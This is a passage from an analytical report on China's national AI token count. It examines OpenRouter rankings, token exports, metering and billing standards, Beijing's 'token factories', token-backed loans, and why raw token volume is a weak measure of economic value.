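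Free models are different, because a developer can leave an agent running on one without monitoring the cost. American companies have benefited too. In autumn 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 rose to the top of OpenRouter's ranking while several popular coding tools offered it free.

A few heavy users can also move a model several places in the rankings. If the education company in IDC's study kept up its busiest rate, it would use 1.4 trillion tokens a week. Ninth place takes 4.37 trillion, so three or four customers like that would put a model there. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, with agents that reuse most of their input, that many tokens would cost about $50,000. Buying a place on the list would be cheap advertising, though there is no evidence that any company has done it.

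Ranking the models by spending would give a very different order. If all the traffic came from 50-step agent tasks, DeepSeek's 100 trillion tokens would have cost developers about $1.1 million at V4.1-Flash's prices, and the 13.94 trillion tokens from American models would have cost about $11 million at Claude Opus 5's. The two American models on the list may well have been cheaper than Opus, so $11 million is probably too high. Even at a fifth of Opus's price, developers would have spent about twice as much on them as on the DeepSeek model.

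### Selling tokens abroad

The OpenRouter figures better support a different claim, that foreigners want Chinese models. Chinese officials call the sale of model services to foreign customers token exports, and state media describe tokens as "going global". MiniMax already earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. Global Times reported that Saudi government agencies made detailed enquiries at MiniMax's stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, though such enquiries may not lead to contracts.

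In the same article, Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering sets three conditions for large-scale exports: models that can program well, hardware that produces tokens quickly, and low prices. Zheng considers the first largely met because some Chinese models had recently become roughly as good at programming as mainstream American ones.

Zheng sees hardware as the main obstacle. Chinese chips already process input well, but their slower memory slows output, so foreign customers may wait longer for an answer. Zheng compares American tokens to sports cars and Chinese ones to buses.

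Zheng's team proposes combining 9,000 Chinese chips for reading input with 1,000 foreign chips for writing output. Mooncake, which Zheng co-authored, divides the work the same way. Zheng expects Chinese chips to catch up in memory within one or two years if domestic manufacturers such as Changxin Memory Technologies learn to make good high-bandwidth memory. Until then, the plan needs foreign chips, which American export controls restrict.

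Even large numbers of cheap tokens bring in little money. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, the Chinese models' 166 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter would be worth $100 million to $300 million a year, depending on how much input comes from the cache. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month in March.

Some of that money wouldn't reach China. When an American company runs a free Chinese model on its own servers, China exports a model but no tokens, and the developer may earn nothing. An industry ministry official cited by Xinhua said Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by the summer. Google's open Gemma models had passed 900 million. Servers often download the same model repeatedly, so these totals don't measure how many people use the models, and there is no public count of the tokens the models produce.

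The administration hasn't said whether it counts tokens by the server's location, the model's origin or the user's location, so it's unclear whether China's national total includes foreign use. Even if it counts by the model's origin, it has no obvious way to collect figures from American companies that host Chinese models.

Including or excluding foreign customers on OpenRouter would barely change the 140 trillion figure. In early April, the listed Chinese models handled 1.9 trillion tokens a day there, 1.3 percent of the national total. By late November they handled about 24 trillion a day, equal to 17 percent of the March total, so the choice could noticeably change any later figure.

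## What the government uses the token count for and what it says about value

Chinese officials use the token count to track how active the AI industry is. They also want the token to become the unit in which companies measure, price and pay for AI services. The count measures activity fairly well, but it is a much weaker measure of value because it includes everything a model processes, whether or not the result is useful.

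### Tokens as a "settlement unit"

At the China Development Forum in March 2026, Liu Liehong said that tokens can be measured, priced and traded, according to ChainCatcher's *Director of the National Data Bureau* (2026). He also called the token a "value anchor" and a "settlement unit" between technology and business, in 网易's wording.

The National Data Administration cares about the token count because data is hard to price. China recognised data as a factor of production in 2019, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026), which puts it in the same official category as land, labour and capital. But a hospital that owns a million labelled scans has no obvious way to work out what they are worth. Liu described one solution in a November speech, which 每经网 summarises. A developer trains a model on the data and sells the model's services by the token,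 so the data earns money when customers use the model.

Suppose the hospital supplies its scans to a model developer, a cloud company runs the finished model, and clinics buy 10 billion tokens at 20 yuan per million, for a total of 200,000 yuan. The server logs record exactly how many tokens each clinic used, but not how much of the money is due to the scans, the model or the chips. The hospital, the developer and the cloud company still have to negotiate their shares. *“炼”出智能经济度量衡* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, calls for a method of assessing these contributions.

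Tokens can clearly be measured and priced, since providers already log and bill them. Trading them is harder, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. According to Xing (邢), Hu Jianbo of the National Institute of Data Development said at the August data expo that a million tokens might be worth a few yuan in ordinary conversation and ten to several hundred times as much in medicine or finance. If Hu is right, a national total that counts all tokens equally is a poor measure of their value.

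The average price of a token can also double within a year, which makes the token a poor measure of value. The state telecoms research academy converted different companies' pricing schemes to a common basis and found that the average for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, presumably per million tokens. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged 117.8 yuan, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026).

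Local governments are building token markets. Inner Mongolia has opened a token trading platform in Hohhot. 邢 reports that Guangdong set up a token trading and service centre on 30 July to bring suppliers together, unify standards and provide independent audits.

### From technical statistic to economic indicator

In March, 人民日报 (2026) reported that Liu had presented the growth in tokens as a sign that data was releasing its value. Three weeks later, on 16 April, the statistics bureau's deputy head, Mao Shengyong, cited the same 140 trillion figure as evidence of breakthroughs in the large-scale commercial use of AI, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 17)* (2026). In July the bureau used a token figure at its press conference on the half-year economic data.

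That month, Yin Hao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called tokens a new factor of production (Jiang, 2026, *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*). A factor of production is an input, so counting tokens would be like counting hours worked, which is useful but doesn't measure what the workers produced.

Tokens were the official theme of the August expo in Guiyang, which attracted 372 companies. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, said there that tokens offered a new way to observe how active AI is and how deeply industry has adopted it, according to China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026).

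At the same event, Hu's institute published a report that includes token services in the output of the data industry. It puts the industry at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, up 15.7 percent. Of this, 4.99 trillion yuan came from data-related software, which includes AI applications, and "data resource products", which include token services.

Token sales can only have been a small part of the 4.99 trillion yuan of output. At 1 yuan per million, all 21,100 trillion tokens in the official total for 2025 would have been worth about 21 billion yuan, or 0.4 percent of that output. The tokens that IDC counted on public clouds would have been worth about 2 billion yuan.

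Beijing's economy and information technology bureau expects the whole token industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan during the 2026–2030 planning period, according to Beijing Daily's *北京首发词元经济专项行动方案* (2026). If that means annual sales of tokens alone, at 1 yuan per million tokens, reaching 1 trillion yuan would take about 2,700 trillion tokens a day, almost 20 times the March count. The forecast presumably includes much else, such as chips, data centres and applications.

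### Metering and billing standards

No national standard for counting or billing tokens seems to have been in force by late November 2026, though work on terminology had moved faster. The national committee for scientific terms announced the term *ciyuan* for trial use on 25 March (李 and 吴, *智能时代的词元经济范式*, 2026). On 8 April the national committee for data standards asked for comments on 22 draft standards (China Daily, *Opinions sought for data terms standards*, 2026), but these cover basic vocabulary and don't help customers check their bills.

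On 25 June an industry alliance began preparing a working group on token services. The telecoms academy leads it, and the 22 organisations involved include Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big telecom operators. The group's plans include standards for metering and billing, according to IT之家's *中国信通院联合华为云等22家单位，筹备成立AIIA词元服务工作组* (2026). The group was still looking for members, and an alliance can't oblige other companies to follow its standards. 证券时报 reports that Guangdong has separately encouraged telecom operators to improve their own standards for pricing tokens.

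The lack of a common measure became a consumer problem in November, when online shops sold tokens during the Singles' Day shopping festival, some for as little as 0.01 yuan. State radio pointed out that different models split the four characters for "artificial intelligence" into one, two or three tokens, according to 吴 (2026), in *“双11”把词元摆上货架 看不见的商品，账怎么算？*. A customer who buys a million tokens for 8 yuan instead of 10 yuan therefore pays more for the same text if the cheaper model needs over 25 percent more tokens to process it.

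Customers can't easily check how many of their tokens came from the cache. Wang Yuntao, a deputy chief engineer at the academy's AI institute, writes in *词元该如何定价？* (2026) that some providers find 90 percent of the input in the cache but bill as if they had found only 10 percent. For the 50-step agent task, with 2.95 million input tokens, this would raise the cost of the input from about 5 cents to 40 cents at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, even though the token count would be correct.

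Wang Yuntao also cites a media test in which some platforms used up to ten times as many tokens as others to solve the same arithmetic puzzle about chickens and rabbits, though all ran the same model. Hidden instructions, longer reasoning or a different way of counting tokens are more likely explanations than differences in how platforms split text, which Wang lists as a possible cause. A model normally uses the same tokenizer wherever it runs.

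The academy has published its first performance baseline for token services. A service must generate at least 55 tokens a second, produce its first token within 0.9 seconds and complete at least 99.9 percent of calls. Wang Yuntao compares this to installing a certified taxi meter. The comparison is misleading because the baseline tests speed and reliability, and a service could meet it while overstating its token count.

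In August the average Chinese model in the academy's tests generated 78 tokens a second but took 1.26 seconds to produce the first token, so it met the standard for speed but not for delay. The academy also found that the same open model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another, according to 澎湃新闻.

Official bodies, like shoppers, need a common measure. In a report published on 23 October, the academy put daily token use in June at about 500 trillion, "nearly four times" the level of December 2025. That implies a little over 125 trillion in December, while the National Data Administration gave 100 trillion. The academy therefore seems to have its own series with a wider scope, which fits the suspicion that the 500 trillion and 140 trillion figures cover different things.

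On 20 November Liu promised better standards for metering, billing and testing the quality of tokens. 每经网's summary of the speech includes no deadline.

### Token factories

In March 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, promoted the idea of future data centres as "token factories" whose income depends on how many tokens they can produce per watt. Prices would range from nothing to about $150 per million tokens for the fastest service, according to 环球网's *“词元”引爆资本热潮* (2026).

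A token factory differs from an ordinary computing centre mainly in that it sells tokens rather than renting out chips. It runs the model itself, so it loses money when its chips are idle. A computing centre's customer installs the model and pays even when the chips are idle. Xing reports that Dai Guohao, chief scientist of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, said at the expo that token factories could also combine different kinds of chips in different places. That could bring business to some of the small local centres that now have too few customers.

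Beijing's first token factory has a daily capacity of 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, or 1 percent of China's daily count in March 2026. At the rate DeepSeek's servers achieved in February 2025, reaching that capacity would take about 3,300 H800 chips and at most about 6 megawatts of power, including cooling. If the factory ran at full capacity all year and sold every token at 1 yuan per million, its revenue would be about 510 million yuan.

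Capacity in tokens also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, while V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion to write one. A factory that switched from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash could therefore advertise perhaps three times the capacity with the same chips.

On 18 September Beijing's city government published a three-year plan for the token economy. The city will grade its token factories by the number of models they support, their speed, the delay before the first token, the share of input they read from cache and their energy efficiency. It will support leading factories and help the industry get land, energy quotas and network connections, according to Xinhua's *北京发布“词元经济十条”* (2026). China News Service's *北京制定专项行动方案发展词元经济* (2026) reports that banks are to develop loans for computing infrastructure and token use, and that software engineers are to retrain in running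 models.

These grading criteria would favour efficient factories, but none measures whether the customer got a correct answer. The cache criterion could reward waste, since an agent that needlessly resends the same text raises the cached share. Chen Guangming, an official at the city's economy bureau, acknowledged that standards for token factories were not yet uniform and that tokens still "idled", which seems to mean that models were generating them to no purpose. The plan therefore also provides for independent quality tests. Chen told Beijing Daily that the government would not set token prices.

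Chen's colleague Zhang Jinrui said that more than half of China's tokens come from Beijing, and cited Doubao's 180 trillion a day. Zhang must be counting at least partly by where companies are based, because Beijing also plans to use computing power in Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. A token from a server in Inner Mongolia could then appear in both Beijing's and Inner Mongolia's totals.

Liu's November warning against low-quality duplicate construction makes sense given how large these factories are relative to the market. IDC estimates that outside customers bought about 9.6 trillion tokens a day through China's public clouds at the end of 2025. Seven factories the size of Beijing's could have supplied all of those tokens. If each of China's roughly 300 prefecture-level cities built one, they could produce 420 trillion tokens a day, and ByteDance and the other big companies would still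 use their own data centres. The market is growing fast, so many more than seven factories may find customers, but a city can't assume that its own will.

Economic Daily reports that some places have renamed existing computing centres "token factories" and applied for support without changing what the centres do. It doesn't name the places.

### The case for counting tokens

The token count has advantages as an indicator. Each token takes chips and electricity to produce, so a company that pays for billions of them presumably expects something in return. Servers log tokens automatically, which is why Liu could give a figure for March before the month was over, while the annual data survey's results for the previous year did not come out until the end of April. Token use also tends to rise when people find more uses for AI, and at Zhipu and MiniMax, revenue rose with it.

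Wang Yuntao expects token use to become an indicator of how far a region or industry has adopted AI, much as economists use electricity output and freight volumes to judge the state of the economy. Economic Daily, which is more critical of the token, agrees that it can help show how active the AI economy is but objects to using the count to assess performance or grant loans.

The comparison with electricity is fair, and it also shows the main weakness of the token count as a measure of value. A country that replaces old light bulbs with efficient ones uses less electricity for the same light, and a better model may likewise need fewer tokens for the same work.

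The argument from cost is also weaker than it looks, because it works best when someone buys the tokens, and customers on public clouds bought only about a tenth of the official total in 2025. ByteDance pays for the chips that run its models, so its internal use isn't free, but no customer has judged whether the result was worth the price. A company that pays for an agent also pays for its failed attempts, which can use more tokens than successful ones.

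### When token use becomes a target

Economic Daily reports that some organisations in China tie token use to rankings and performance reviews, and warns that this rewards volume over results. It names no employers and gives no numbers, so the practice may be rare. The "tokenmaxxing" study mentioned earlier cites similar reports.

Experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest why ranking staff by tokens is a bad incentive. Beyond a certain point, extra tokens didn't make the agents more accurate. An employer using such a ranking would give the most credit for the longest run, even if the shortest had produced the same repair.

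Raising a token count can also be very cheap. Economic Daily notes that 10 billion tokens might be serious reasoning or mostly cached text. The table shows what 10 billion tokens would cost at September 2026 prices.

| Kind of token | Cost of 10 billion |
|---|---|
| Cached input, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $30 |
| New input, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $1,500 |
| Output, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $6,000 |
| Output, Claude Opus 5 | $250,000 |

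(The DeepSeek prices are off-peak.)

This matters more when loans depend on the count. In Beijing's economic development area, six banks have offered AI companies nearly 2 billion yuan in credit under a "token loan" scheme. The loans are meant for companies that have few buildings or machines to offer as security, so lenders look at monthly token use and contracts for computing power instead. In *词元经济*, 杨 and 安 (2026) warn that companies could inflate their token use to borrow more. If a bank looked only at the total, $30 worth of cached text could make a company look busy. 杨 and 安 recommend that banks check token use against contracts and payments.

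Subsidies create a similar temptation. Since July, companies in Guizhou have been able to claim up to 500,000 yuan towards buying tokens, according to 邢. At 1 yuan per million, that would pay for 500 billion tokens, enough for about 170,000 of the 50-step agent tasks. The subsidy could help a small company try something useful that it couldn't otherwise afford. But the benefit depends on what the company buys, and the purchase raises the token count even if nothing useful comes of it.

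### How the count can fall while output rises

Suppose a software company gives an agent 100 faults to repair each day. Each run takes 50 steps and uses 2.97 million tokens, including 15,000 of output, and 60 percent of the runs succeed. The company then switches to a better model that takes 25 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Because the agent rereads its context at every step, halving the steps cuts the tokens per run by 71 percent. The company then raises the agent's workload to 120 faults a day.

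| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a day | 100 | 120 |
| Tokens per run | 2.97 million | 0.86 million |
| Tokens a day | 297 million | 103 million |
| Successful repairs a day | 60 | 96 |
| Tokens per successful repair | 4.9 million | 1.1 million |

The company makes 60 percent more repairs with 65 percent fewer tokens. If all of China's token use had changed in this way in March, the national count would have fallen from 140 trillion to about 49 trillion a day, and anyone using it to measure value would have wrongly concluded that value had fallen sharply.

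In practice, the company would probably attempt more repairs if each one were cheaper. Dai Guohao expects efficiency gains to keep increasing demand for tokens, and China's count has so far risen even as models have improved. If the company attempted about 346 repairs a day, it would use as many tokens as before but complete 277 repairs, more than four times as many as with the old model.

### Better measures

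Economic Daily proposes a conversion rate between models, similar to purchasing-power comparisons for currencies. An independent body would run a standard collection of texts through every tokenizer and regularly publish how many tokens each one needs. For example, 34 GPT-4 tokens would equal 24 GPT-4o tokens, based on the Chinese greeting that OpenAI used. This would be fairly easy, and it would correct for tokenizer changes. The newspaper mentions one company whose altered tokenizer produced about 30 percent more tokens from the same text.

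But a conversion rate would make no difference in the repair example if both models used the same tokenizer. Revenue would have the same problem, because at a constant price per token, the company's spending would fall by 65 percent while its repairs increased. Still, revenue shows what customers will pay and is much harder to inflate with cached text. Economic Daily also calls for independent checks on metering and a public index of token prices, which would make revenue easier to compare.

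Counting completed tasks would give the right answer in the example, because the company can test whether each repair works. Customer-service departments could count the complaints they resolve, and factories could count the faults they detect. No such test exists for a conversation, a story or a summary, so completed tasks can't replace the national count. Tokens adjusted for quality would cover more uses, but someone would have to decide how many tokens from a weak model equal one from a strong model, and that ratio would differ between translation and programming.

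A more modest improvement would be to publish the count in parts. Providers already record new input, cached input and output separately because they charge different prices for them. They also know which tokens they sold and which they used themselves. With those figures, anyone could see whether a rise in the national total came from paying customers or from agents rereading the same text.
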